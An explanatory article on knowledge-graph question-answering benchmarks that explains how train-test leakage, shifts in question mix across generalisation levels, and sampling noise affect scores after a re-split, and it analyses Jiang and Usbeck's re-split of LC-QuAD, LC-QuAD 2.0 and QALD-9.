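# Why scores fall when a question-answering benchmark is re-split: leakage, question mix and real capability gaps

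## How question-answering systems are scored, and the three levels of generalisation

Knowledge-graph question answering is the task of answering questions in ordinary language from a database of facts. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. They use one part of a benchmark to train a system and another part to test it, so the test score depends on how the questions are divided as well as on the system. When researchers divide the same questions differently (a re-split), the same system often scores lower. Interpreting the lower score correctly requires knowing how the scoring works and the different ways a test question can be new to a system.

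### Knowledge graphs and logical forms

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o) in *Delegate or Pay* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026). Two such facts are (Canada, instance of, country) and (Canada, continent, North America). In the simplest definition in the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), entities are points and relations are labelled arrows between them. Most benchmarks are built on the large public graphs Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata. A graph usually also has an ontology, which lists the classes that exist (such as country, theatre and rocket engine) and the relations that can join them.

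Take the question "How many countries are on the continent of North America?", an example from Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*. To get its answer out of Wikidata, a system can translate it into SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs:

```
SELECT (COUNT(?x) AS ?n) WHERE {
  ?x wdt:P31 wd:Q6256 .
  ?x wdt:P30 wd:Q49 .
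}
```

Wikidata identifies everything by number. `wdt:P31` is the relation "instance of", `wdt:P30` is "continent", `wd:Q6256` is the class "country" and `wd:Q49` is North America. The two middle lines therefore select every ?x that is a country and lies in North America, and COUNT returns how many there are. The query is the question's logical form. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) requires a correct logical form to return the right answer and to represent the meaning of the question. A query about something else would therefore be wrong even if it happened to return the same number.

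The relations, classes and functions in a logical form are its schema items. Here they are COUNT, "instance of", "continent" and "country". North America is a named entity, not a schema item, because replacing it with Africa changes the answer but not the structure of the query.

Some systems explore the graph step by step instead of writing a query. Terrenzi and Ayvaz describe language-model agents that read the relations of one entity, follow one of them and then decide where to go next. Such an agent may return an answer without a complete logical form, which affects the choice of metric.

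### Splits and scores

Machine learning researchers normally divide a dataset into three parts that share no examples. They train the system on the training set, compare versions and settings on the development set (or validation set), and measure the final version on the test set. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that without this separation, the test score would not accurately measure how well a model generalises to new examples.

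The simplest way to divide the data is to split the question-query pairs at random. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) reports that most early datasets did this in text-to-SQL, the neighbouring field that translates questions into queries over relational databases. Later datasets were split by query, so that no SQL query occurs in more than one part, or by database, so that the test databases are new to the system.

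Three metrics recur in the results:

- **Exact match** is the share of questions for which the system's output agrees completely with the reference.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the system returned), computed for each question and then averaged.
- **Hits@1** is the share of questions for which the system's top-ranked answer is among the correct ones. *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula.

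The choice of metric can change a system's score a good deal. Suppose a system is asked to list Chad's six neighbours and returns four countries, of which three are right, with a right one at the top. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6, so F1 is 0.6, while Hits@1 is 1 and exact match on the answers is 0.

Exact match also has two definitions. *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GrailQA benchmark, compares logical forms and accepts any query equivalent in meaning to the reference. *KBQA-R1* (2025), which reports results on the same benchmark, instead checks whether the predicted set of answers matches the reference set. The second definition gives credit to a wrong query that happens to return the right answers, so two columns headed "EM" are not always comparable.

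A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their average score on the test questions. On DKI Lab's *GrailQA* page, developers submit a system and the organisers score it on a test set whose labels they do not release. They rank systems by F1 alone so that those that do not produce logical forms can compete. The page also has separate rankings for two kinds of harder question, but papers tend to quote the overall average, which does not show which questions a system got right.

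### Leakage between training and test questions

Leakage is information in the training data that lets a system answer test questions without the ability under test. Benchmark builders generally avoid the crudest form, copying a test question into the training set, but a random split does not remove subtler forms.

A test question can repeat a training question in different words. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three benchmarks with random splits and no exact duplicates, and still found pairs such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in training. A system that stores the training questions and returns the answer to the most similar one gets this test question right without consulting any source of facts.

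A test question can also repeat a query pattern from the training data with different names in it. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues give the example of asking which states border Texas and which border Massachusetts. The two SQL queries differ, so a check for duplicates misses the overlap, yet a system that has learned the first query only has to change the name to produce the second. They built a template baseline, which picks a query pattern from the training data and fills in the slots with words from the question. It cannot produce a new pattern, but it was still competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. Linjordet and Balog raise the same concern about knowledge-graph benchmarks with questions generated from templates. They call a random partition of such data "leaky" and one that keeps whole templates out of training "sanitized".

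The last form arises when benchmark builders make several questions out of one. ComplexWebQuestions, a Freebase benchmark of 34,689 questions, was made by adding conditions to the 4,737 seed questions of a smaller dataset. *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) gives three questions made from the seed "Who was the president of Pakistan in 1980?" One identifies the country by its currency, another by the province of Balochistan, and a third by its capital, and the answer to all three is Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. If one of them is in the training set and another in the test set, a system can learn to associate "1980" and "Pakistan" with that name and skip the reasoning. A random split makes this overlap nearly unavoidable. If four-fifths of the questions go into training, the probability that a test question with six others from the same seed has at least one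 of them in training is 1 − 0.2⁶, or above 99.9%.

Whether a shared query pattern counts as leakage depends on what the score is meant to measure. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues concede that for a narrow domain, with a dataset that covers everything a user might ask, the traditional split is a useful measure of robustness to different phrasings of known queries. The same score is misleading as evidence that a system can compose queries it has never seen.

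### Three levels of generalisation

Gu and colleagues turned that distinction into a classification. Write S for the set of all schema items, S(train) for those that occur in at least one training question, and S(q) for those in the logical form of a test question q. Suppose, to keep things small, that the training set consists of two questions: the one about North America, and "What is the capital of Peru?" Then S(train) contains COUNT, "instance of", "country", "continent" and "capital". The following invented test questions fall at the three levels:

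| Level | Condition | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | S(q) ⊆ S(train), and the test questions follow the training distribution | How many countries are on the continent of Africa? |
| Compositional | S(q) ⊆ S(train), but no training question has the logical form of q | What are the capitals of the countries on the continent of Asia? |
| Zero-shot | at least one s ∈ S(q) with s ∉ S(train) | Which countries on the continent of Africa share a border with Chad? |

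The abbreviation i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual statistical assumption that test cases come from the same source as training cases. The Africa question repeats a known pattern with a new name. The question about Asian capitals uses only familiar pieces, but no training question joins "capital" to "continent". In the last row, "shares border with" is a relation that training never touched. (The term "zero-shot" has another common use, for prompting a language model without worked examples, which has nothing to do with this one.)

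"Logical form" in the compositional row has to mean the form with the names left blank. Otherwise the Africa question would also count as compositional just because it mentions Africa.

A question's level also depends on what S(q) includes. Gu and colleagues include classes, but Jiang and Usbeck's entry for the North America question lists COUNT, P30 and P31 and omits the class "country", which has the same kind of Wikidata identifier as North America. Because no training question involves the class "volcano", "How many volcanoes are on the continent of Africa?" is a zero-shot question under Gu and colleagues' definition, but it would contain nothing new under the shorter list.

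A question's level depends on the training set as well as the question's wording. Adding "Which countries share a border with Laos?" to the two training questions moves the Chad question from zero-shot to compositional. Adding "Which countries on the continent of Asia share a border with Laos?" instead moves it to i.i.d. Removing the North America question makes the Africa question zero-shot, because COUNT and "continent" no longer appear in training. Jiang and Usbeck's labelling procedure therefore uses both a question and a training set, which is why they could re-split existing datasets by level without writing new questions.

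### Why i.i.d. testing was not enough

Gu and colleagues begin their argument with the size of knowledge graphs. The part of Freebase they use has 2,038 classes, 6,265 relations and over 45 million entities. WebQuestions, a well-known benchmark drawn from Google search logs, covers 661 relations. Two-step questions alone could in principle combine the 6,265 relations into about 39 million ordered pairs. Most of these would be meaningless, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to annotate. No training set will therefore represent what users go on to ask. A developer could deploy a system anyway and retrain it on the questions it fails, but users would keep running into failures in every round.

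This argument applies to large, open-ended graphs, and is weaker for a flight-booking database with a few dozen kinds of request. For large graphs, the paper also gives evidence that i.i.d. questions can hide a big difference between systems. Gu and colleagues tested two variants of a system that lists candidate queries around the entities in a question and picks the best-scoring one. One variant used GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed vector. The other used BERT, a pretrained language model that processes the question and the schema items together. Their F1 scores were almost the same on i.i.d. questions (67.3 for GloVe and 67.0 for BERT), but on zero-shot questions GloVe scored 33.8 and BERT scored 55.7.

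### GrailQA

To test all the levels at once, Gu and colleagues built GrailQA, a benchmark of 64,331 questions over Freebase. An algorithm traversed the ontology and generated logical forms with up to four relations and at most one function, such as counting or a superlative. Graduate students kept the 86.5% that a real user might plausibly ask about and wrote a plain question for each. Crowd workers then reworded these questions, and other workers checked the rewordings. Finally, Gu and colleagues swapped in other entities and combined the resulting logical forms with different wordings. In a sample they checked by hand, 5.6% of questions did not match their logical form.

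The 64,331 questions come from 4,969 canonical logical forms, about thirteen questions for each. In a random split, nearly every test question would have had a relative in training with the same pattern but a different name or wording. The authors controlled the split instead, with 44,337 questions for training, 6,763 for validation and 13,231 for testing. Half of the test questions are zero-shot and come from ten subject domains that the authors kept out of training. A quarter are compositional, with canonical logical forms absent from training, and a quarter are i.i.d. The authors chose these shares, and an algorithm generated the logical forms, so the shares don't measure how often real users ask each kind of question.

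The overall score depends on the share of test questions at each level. The BERT variant's F1 was 67.0 on i.i.d., 53.9 on compositional and 55.7 on zero-shot questions. Weighting these by a quarter, a quarter and a half gives 58.1, close to the paper's overall F1 of 58.0. The system did slightly better on zero-shot than on compositional questions, so the levels are not a reliable scale of difficulty. They describe what was missing from the training set, and how much a gap lowers the score depends on the system and on the questions at that level.

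## How a changed mix of questions moves an average score

The calculation that gave GrailQA's overall score works for any benchmark whose questions fall into levels. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot questions in a test set (its question mix), and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be a system's average scores on them. The overall score is

```
S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ = Σ wₖsₖ
```

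For any metric that averages a value over questions, such as exact match, Hits@1 or per-question F1, the overall score is the average of the scores at each level, weighted by that level's share of the questions. If the shares change, the overall score can fall a long way even when the system does as well as before at every level.

Take two invented systems. System A is very good at familiar query patterns and poor at everything else, while system B is more even.

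| System | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall, mix 80/15/5 | Overall, mix 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 79.5 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 45 | 57.75 | 49.5 |

A leads B by 21.75 points with the first mix but trails by 4.5 with the second, although neither system's answers have changed. A's average falls by 34.5 points and B's by only 8.25, because A's scores vary more between levels. A system that leads because of one heavily weighted level can lose the most when that level's weight shrinks.

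### Mix effect and within-level effect

Usually the scores inside the levels change too. Write w′ₖ and s′ₖ for the shares and scores on the new split. Adding and subtracting Σw′ₖsₖ, the score that the system would get on the new mix with its old within-level scores, gives

```
S′ − S = Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)sₖ + Σw′ₖ(s′ₖ − sₖ)
```

The sum containing w′ₖ − wₖ is the mix effect, and the sum containing s′ₖ − sₖ is the within-level effect. But one could just as well add and subtract Σwₖs′ₖ, which gives

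```
S′ − S = Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)s′ₖ + Σwₖ(s′ₖ − sₖ)
```

Both equations are exact, but they can give very different answers. If system A's i.i.d. score also drops from 90 to 60 on the new split while its other two scores stay the same, its overall score falls 40.5 points, from 79.5 to 39.

| Weights used | Mix effect | Within-level effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores, new mix | −34.5 | −6 |
| New scores, old mix | −16.5 | −24 |
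| Average of old and new | −25.5 | −15 |

A loss of 30 points on i.i.d. questions lowers the overall score by 24 points when they make up 80% of the test, and by 6 points when they make up 20%. Which mix to use depends on what one wants to know. If the 30 points came from leakage, the old score was too high by 24 points, because i.i.d. questions made up 80% of the old test.

The averaged version goes back to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955 in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". Demographers faced the same problem when they compared death rates in populations with different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write her formula out. In the present notation it is

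```
S′ − S = Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)(sₖ + s′ₖ)/2 + Σ(s′ₖ − sₖ)(wₖ + w′ₖ)/2
```

Kitagawa's method requires only the shares and rates, not individual records, so a reader can apply it to any paper that reports scores by level. Kitagawa also had a three-component version, which keeps the interaction between the two changes separate. For system A, this version gives a mix effect of −34.5, a within-level effect of −24 and an interaction of +18.

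Averaging the effects calculated with the old and new mixes can hide the fact that they have opposite signs. Suppose a system loses 10 points on i.i.d. questions and gains 10 on zero-shot questions. The within-level effect is −7.5 with the old mix and +3 with the new one, and their average, −2.25, suggests a slight decline. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, checked for such sign changes in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, the regression method that economists use for the same purpose. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets when they switched the reference group, though only 2 of these changes were statistically significant at the 5% level. They recommend always reporting the results with each group as the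 reference, which for a re-split benchmark takes one extra line of arithmetic.

Neither direction identifies a cause. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies Kitagawa's method to deaths among women and men, describes the decomposition as "arithmetic" that identifies no mechanism by itself. Likewise, a within-level effect of −24 could come from removing leaked questions, a less useful training set or harder questions.

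### When two systems change places

Let dₖ be A's score minus B's score at level k. On a shared test set A's lead is Σwₖdₖ, which for the two invented systems is

```
lead = 30w₁ − 10w₂ − 15w₃
```

A changed mix can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each scores higher than the other on at least one level. A system that scores higher on every level wins under every mix. If each system leads on some level, each would win on a test set made up entirely of questions from a level where it leads.

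If A leads B by p points on i.i.d. questions and trails by q points on the rest, their average scores are equal when the i.i.d. share is q/(p + q). Here q is between 10 and 15, depending on the mix of the other questions. A therefore leads whenever more than a third of the questions are i.i.d., and B leads whenever fewer than a quarter are.

Calculating this share helps distinguish a serious reversal from a trivial one. In the GrailQA paper, the GloVe variant was 0.3 points ahead of the BERT variant on i.i.d. questions and 21.9 points behind on zero-shot questions. On a test containing only these two types of question, GloVe would come first only if more than 98.6% of the questions were i.i.d.

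In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit for questions on a continuous scale of difficulty. If L is the fastest rate at which one system's lead changes along the scale, and W is the average distance the questions must move to turn one mix into the other, then the new mix can change the lead by at most L × W. It therefore cannot reverse a lead larger than that. When they compared 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, 10 had a W of at least a tenth of the scale. An even spread is only a neutral default, though, and a benchmark that departs from it may still match what its users need.

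Rankings change more often when the systems' scores are close and the weights change a lot. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and in 19% when the weights varied less. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), weights that accounted for related prompts moved some models by up to 5 places out of 14. But in *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and left the ranking broadly the same, with the same models first and last. A drop in every model's score is therefore poor evidence that the old ranking was wrong.

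A and B change places because each scores higher at some levels. These reversals resemble Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the whole, but they have a different cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the fatality rate was higher in Italy overall but higher in China within every age group. That can happen only if the cases in the two countries have different age mixes. Two systems scored on the same test set share one mix, so a system that wins at every level must also win overall.

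Comparing scores from two splits can produce a true Simpson's paradox. Suppose a new version of A scores 92, 45 and 35, better than the old version at all three levels. It averages 49.4 on the 20/30/50 mix, while the old version's published score on the 80/15/5 mix is 79.5.

### What the formula leaves out

In the table of A and B, only the weights changed. An actual re-split also changes the training set, so researchers retrain the system and test a different one. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for comparing a model with its retrained replacement, has separate terms for the change in the model, the shift in the inputs, and how well each model generalises from its training data. It compares the two models on data from the original source, whereas a re-split also changes the test questions.

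Retraining also makes it hard to separate the mix effect from leakage. Suppose a test question has a near-copy in the old training set. It counts as i.i.d., and the system gets it right by adapting the copy. The new split removes every question with the same relation from training, so the test question becomes zero-shot and the system gets it wrong. The test set now has one fewer i.i.d. question and one more zero-shot question, so the decomposition can count the lost point as part of the mix effect. Leakage may therefore have inflated the old score even when the mix effect is large.

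Levels are also coarse. Suppose the zero-shot level contains one-step questions, on which a system scores 50, and three-step questions, on which it scores 10. If the share of three-step questions rises from half to three quarters, the zero-shot score drops from 30 to 20. The formula counts this drop as a within-level effect, although it comes from a change in the mix of questions inside the level. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) makes the general point that standard adjustments deal only with the observable part of a shift. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors, so the number of steps could be added as a second factor. But each extra factor leaves fewer questions in each group, which makes the group scores noisier.

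Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for that noise. If a system answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, and that of the difference between scores on two independent test sets, are

```
SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)
SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)
```

For F1, which can take values between 0 and 1 on a single question, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. If a system's zero-shot score falls from 40% to 30% with 50 questions in each test set, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 28.6 points to a rise of 8.6. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the interval would exclude zero.

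The independence assumption can fail in two ways. Old and new test sets drawn from the same pool may share questions, and because scores on shared questions tend to move together, the formula then overstates the error. Questions may also come in families, such as several wordings of one query. The formula then usually understates the error, because thirteen related questions carry less information than thirteen unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without.

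Re-weighting an old score to a new mix makes it noisier. With 1,000 questions, system A's old test set would have only 50 zero-shot ones. Under the old mix, those 50 contribute little to the score, and the overall standard error is about 1.1 points. If they are re-weighted to represent half of a new test set, the standard error rises to about 3.5 points.

Noise is also one reason a leading model tends to score lower on a new test set. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyses this "winner's curse" on leaderboards. Each model's score may be unbiased on its own, but sorting by score favours models that were lucky on that set of questions. The winner's lead should therefore shrink, on average, on fresh questions, even with the same mix and no leakage. Small leads are common. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a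 third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Attributing a fall to different kinds of shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that can work with the inputs themselves as well as with a few labelled levels. It takes one model and two distributions of data: P, on which the model was trained, and Q, on which it does worse. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average error on an input x under each. These can be compared only for inputs that occur in both, so the authors define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common to P and Q:

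```
s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))
```

In practice they train a classifier to guess which dataset an input came from, and use its probabilities to re-weight both datasets towards S. The increase in error then splits into three terms:

- **E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]**: inputs that P and Q share are harder than the usual inputs in P.
- **E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]**: the relation between inputs and correct outcomes has changed.
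- **E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]**: inputs that are rare or absent in P are harder.

Cai and colleagues tested this method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, leaving out education. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in inputs. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the method attributed 17.2 points to inputs rare or absent in training, and almost nothing to the other terms.

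The method also accepts a label, such as a question's level, in place of the full input. When system A's i.i.d. score falls from 90 to 60, S is a mix of roughly 52/33/15. The three terms are 14.8, 15.7 and 10.0 points, and the second is close to the 15 points from Kitagawa's average. S is another choice of reference mix and could be defined differently, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the definition.

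The method needs some overlap between the old and new data. If the old test set had no zero-shot questions, for example, there is no old zero-shot score to compare. The loss must also be an average over examples, so the method works with the per-question F1 usual in knowledge-graph question answering but not with an F1 computed once over a whole dataset.

The most restrictive assumption for a re-split is that the model stays fixed. A system that never trained on the benchmark meets this assumption, because the re-split does not change the system. Moving a question from one part of a benchmark to another does not change its correct answer, so with the full question as input and a fixed system, the middle term should be zero apart from noise. Any larger value most likely comes from retraining.

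## Re-splitting three knowledge-graph benchmarks by level

GrailQA's levels were designed in advance, and annotators wrote new questions to fill them. Jiang and Usbeck (2022) sought to test generalisation more cheaply by keeping an existing benchmark's questions and dividing them differently. They first surveyed 25 datasets to see which levels the existing test sets covered. Then they re-split three of them and compared the scores of three systems on the old and new versions.

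### The survey of 25 datasets

The datasets date from 2013 to 2021. Twelve of them use Freebase, seven Wikidata and four DBpedia, and the other two use smaller graphs about films and events. The Freebase datasets have a practical problem, because Freebase has been read-only since 2015 and was discontinued in 2016 (Walter and Bast, 2026, *GRISP*).

Jiang and Usbeck rate 14 of the 25 datasets on the three levels. They conclude that many datasets either cannot be used to train a system that generalises or rely on outdated graphs. Later papers cite the survey for narrower findings. *HOME-KGQA* (Egami, Ohta and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that most datasets cannot test compositional generalisation, and *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) cites it as showing that SimpleQuestions and WebQuestionsSP test only the i.i.d. level.

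SimpleQuestions also shows a limit of re-splitting, which can only rearrange the combinations of relations that a dataset already has. Every query in SimpleQuestions contains a single triple, so there are no combinations to hold out.

### How a question gets its level

The labelling rule assigns each test question to one of the three levels by comparing its set of schema items with those of the training questions. As in GrailQA, a question is zero-shot if it contains an item that never appears in training. If all its items appear in training, it is i.i.d. when some training question has exactly the same set, and compositional otherwise.

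This is easy to compute, but a set does not record how its items fit together. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025), a later benchmark, includes the question "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?", whose set is {spouse, child}. "Who is the child of the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson?" has the same set, but its query follows the relations in the opposite order. If only the first question is in the training data, the rule labels the second i.i.d., whereas Gu and colleagues' definition, which compares whole logical forms, would label it compositional. Some questions in the i.i.d. group may therefore require a structure that the system has never seen.

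### The re-splitting algorithm

The procedure pools all the questions of a benchmark, ignores the old division and works in five steps:

1. Group the questions by their set of schema items.
2. Draw whole groups as candidates for the zero-shot level.
3. From what remains, draw whole groups as candidates for the compositional level.
4. From what then remains, draw individual questions for the i.i.d. level, leaving others from the same groups behind. Whatever is left is the training set.
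5. Label every drawn question again by comparing it with the final training set.

Suppose a small pool contains four groups of questions: the number of countries on a continent, {COUNT, instance of, continent}; capitals, {capital}; the capitals of the countries on a continent, {capital, instance of, continent}; and the countries that border a given country, {instance of, shares border with}. The zero-shot draw takes the whole border group, and the compositional draw takes the whole group about capitals on a continent. The i.i.d. draw then takes a few questions from each of the other two groups.

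The last step is needed because a question's level depends on the final training set, so the first label is only a guess. The border questions would not be zero-shot if another group with "shares border with" stayed in training. A later draw can also make a question zero-shot by removing the last training question that contains one of its relations.

The GitHub organisation KGQA hosts the code and the re-split data. Its README lists the settings, including a sampling ratio for each level. The final question mix depends both on these ratios and on how many questions share each set of items. LC-QuAD and LC-QuAD 2.0 have the same ratios (0.6 for zero-shot, 0.1 for compositional and 0.2 for i.i.d.), but 14% of the held-out questions are zero-shot in one and 27% in the other. All the datasets were re-split with a single random seed, 42, so the results don't show how much the mix or the scores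 would vary from one draw to another.

### Three benchmarks before and after

LC-QuAD has 5,000 questions over DBpedia. *LC-QuAD 2.0*, the paper that introduced its successor, describes LC-QuAD as the largest dataset of complex questions with SPARQL queries at the time of its release. The successor has about 30,000 questions over Wikidata. Its builders generated queries from templates, turned them into stilted template questions, and had crowd workers rewrite these in natural English and paraphrase them. QALD-9 comes from a long-running series of question-answering challenges and has 558 questions over DBpedia.

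An asterisk marks the re-split version. The level columns are percentages calculated from the counts in the README.

| Benchmark | Training | Development | Test | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD | 4,000 | – | 1,000 | 43.4 | 55.9 | 0.7 |
| LC-QuAD* | 3,420 | 521 | 1,059 | 20.9 | 64.6 | 14.4 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 24,177 | – | 6,044 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0* | 20,321 | 3,267 | 6,633 | 40.5 | 32.7 | 26.8 |
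| QALD-9 | 408 | – | 150 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| QALD-9* | 385 | – | 173 | 8.1 | 23.7 | 68.2 |

Only LC-QuAD 2.0 originally had a mostly i.i.d. test set. More than half of LC-QuAD's original test questions were compositional, and QALD-9's were spread almost evenly over the three levels because its 408 training questions cover only a small part of DBpedia. The original scores on these two benchmarks therefore measured more than i.i.d. performance.

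The published counts have some faults. In the paper's table of statistics, the two LC-QuAD 2.0 rows add up only if some of their entries are swapped. The README lists them in the order that adds up, which is the order used above. The level counts for LC-QuAD* total 1,580, which is the development and test questions combined (521 + 1,059), and the LC-QuAD 2.0* counts also combine the two sets. The percentages therefore describe the test set alone only if the development questions are a representative sample. The README also lists a validation size of zero for LC-QuAD 2.0, but the split beside it has 3,267 development questions, so running the listed settings will probably produce different files.

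### The three systems

In *Knowledge Graph Question Answering using Graph-Pattern Isomorphism*, Vollmers, Jalota and colleagues (2021) present TeBaQA, a template-based system built on the observation that SPARQL queries come in a small number of basic shapes. Two queries have the same shape if their graph patterns match once the names and relations are blanked out. TeBaQA learns to choose a shape for a question and then fills it in, much as the template baseline does in text-to-SQL. Its reported results on QALD-9 and LC-QuAD were comparable to those of other systems.

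HGNet builds the shape itself, in a first phase that *Outlining and Filling* (2021) calls outlining. It adds vertices and connections to an abstract graph one step at a time until it outputs "End". The second phase fills the blanks in the outline with items from the knowledge graph. HGNet can therefore produce structures that no training query had.

BART is a general pretrained language model that generates one text from another. Here it generates a SPARQL query from the question, token by token, and isn't limited to a fixed set of query shapes.

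Jiang and Usbeck report these overall F1 scores:

| System | Benchmark | Original | Re-split | Change | Standard error of the change (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBaQA | LC-QuAD | 2.54 | 0 | −2.54 | 0.5 |
| BART | LC-QuAD | 22.38 | 26.55 | +4.17 | 1.9 |
| HGNet | LC-QuAD | 52.14 | 49.48 | −2.66 | 2.2 |
| BART | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 4.11 | 2.91 | −1.20 | 0.3 |
| TeBaQA | QALD-9 | 12.08 | 9.98 | −2.10 | 3.5 |

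The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the largest standard error that independent questions could produce. A question's F1 lies between 0 and 1, so if the average is p, the variance of the question scores is at most p(1 − p). The column uses that maximum and the size of each test set in the usual standard-error formula. Questions that share a template are not independent, so the true error could be larger.

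Two of the four falls are small enough to be chance. TeBaQA's fall on QALD-9 is well within the sampling error of tests with 150 and 173 questions, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of almost 5. HGNet's fall is about 1.2 standard errors. The other three changes, including BART's rise on LC-QuAD, are too large for sampling error alone to explain well.

### Did TeBaQA lose leaked templates?

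Jiang and Usbeck attribute TeBaQA's losses to leakage through templates, which the re-split is supposed to stop.

The change in question mix cannot fully explain TeBaQA's fall to zero on LC-QuAD. An average F1 of zero means it scored zero at every level, so it would have scored zero on the re-split test set under any question mix, including the old one.

But the same fact also counts against the leakage explanation. The i.i.d. questions in LC-QuAD* have exactly the same schema items as some training question, so their templates should usually still be available, yet TeBaQA got none of them right either. The algorithm also holds out sets of schema items, whereas TeBaQA's templates are query shapes with the relations left blank. A question about a new relation can have the most common shape in the training set, so removing relations from training may leave TeBaQA with nearly all its templates.

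The low starting score is a further reason for doubt. An F1 of 2.54 on 1,000 questions equals about 25 correct answers. The system was hardly working in this experiment even before the re-split, although its authors had reported competitive results on LC-QuAD. Whatever caused that poor performance could also explain the loss of the last 25 answers. A template leak may have contributed, but a system that scored well on the original split would have been a much better test of it.

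### Did the new mix lower BART's score?

For BART, Jiang and Usbeck call the change an "artifact" of the new balance between levels. They do not separate the mix effect from the within-level effect, but their scores by level make it possible. Weighting BART's old level scores by the new mix of LC-QuAD 2.0* gives 3.22, which is the score BART would have had if only the mix had changed:

```
old scores, old mix     4.11
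old scores, new mix     3.22
new scores, new mix     2.91

mix effect              3.22 − 4.11 = −0.89
within-level effect     2.91 − 3.22 = −0.31
```

About three quarters of the 1.2-point fall comes from the change in question mix. The remaining 0.31 points is about one standard error, so there is no clear sign that BART became worse within the levels. On this benchmark the arithmetic supports the paper, although moving a question with a leaked near-copy from the i.i.d. level to another level also counts as a mix effect.

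The result is weak evidence about generalisation, however, because BART could hardly answer any of the questions. I.i.d. questions made up 76.5% of the old test set, so an overall score of 4.11 means that BART's F1 on them was at most 5.4. That left very little room for its score to fall on unfamiliar questions.

*Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (Banerjee, Nair and colleagues, 2022), a paper co-written by Usbeck for the same conference, gave BART the correct entities and relations with each question, so the model only had to arrange them into a query. BART's F1 was 64 on LC-QuAD 2.0 and 84 on LC-QuAD. The smaller version of T5, a similar pretrained model, scored 92 and 90. The comparison with 4.11 is not exact, because Banerjee and colleagues took the first of ten candidate queries that returned anything and dropped test questions whose reference query no longer worked. Still,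 most of the difference probably comes from finding the right identifiers rather than composing the query, since Wikidata's identifiers are numbers and a model can't infer P30 from the word "continent".

Small technical choices can also bring scores close to zero, as happened when Banerjee and colleagues fed web addresses to T5 without special treatment. The model failed because it broke the addresses into fragments and could not reassemble them. Representing each address prefix by a single reserved token solved the problem.

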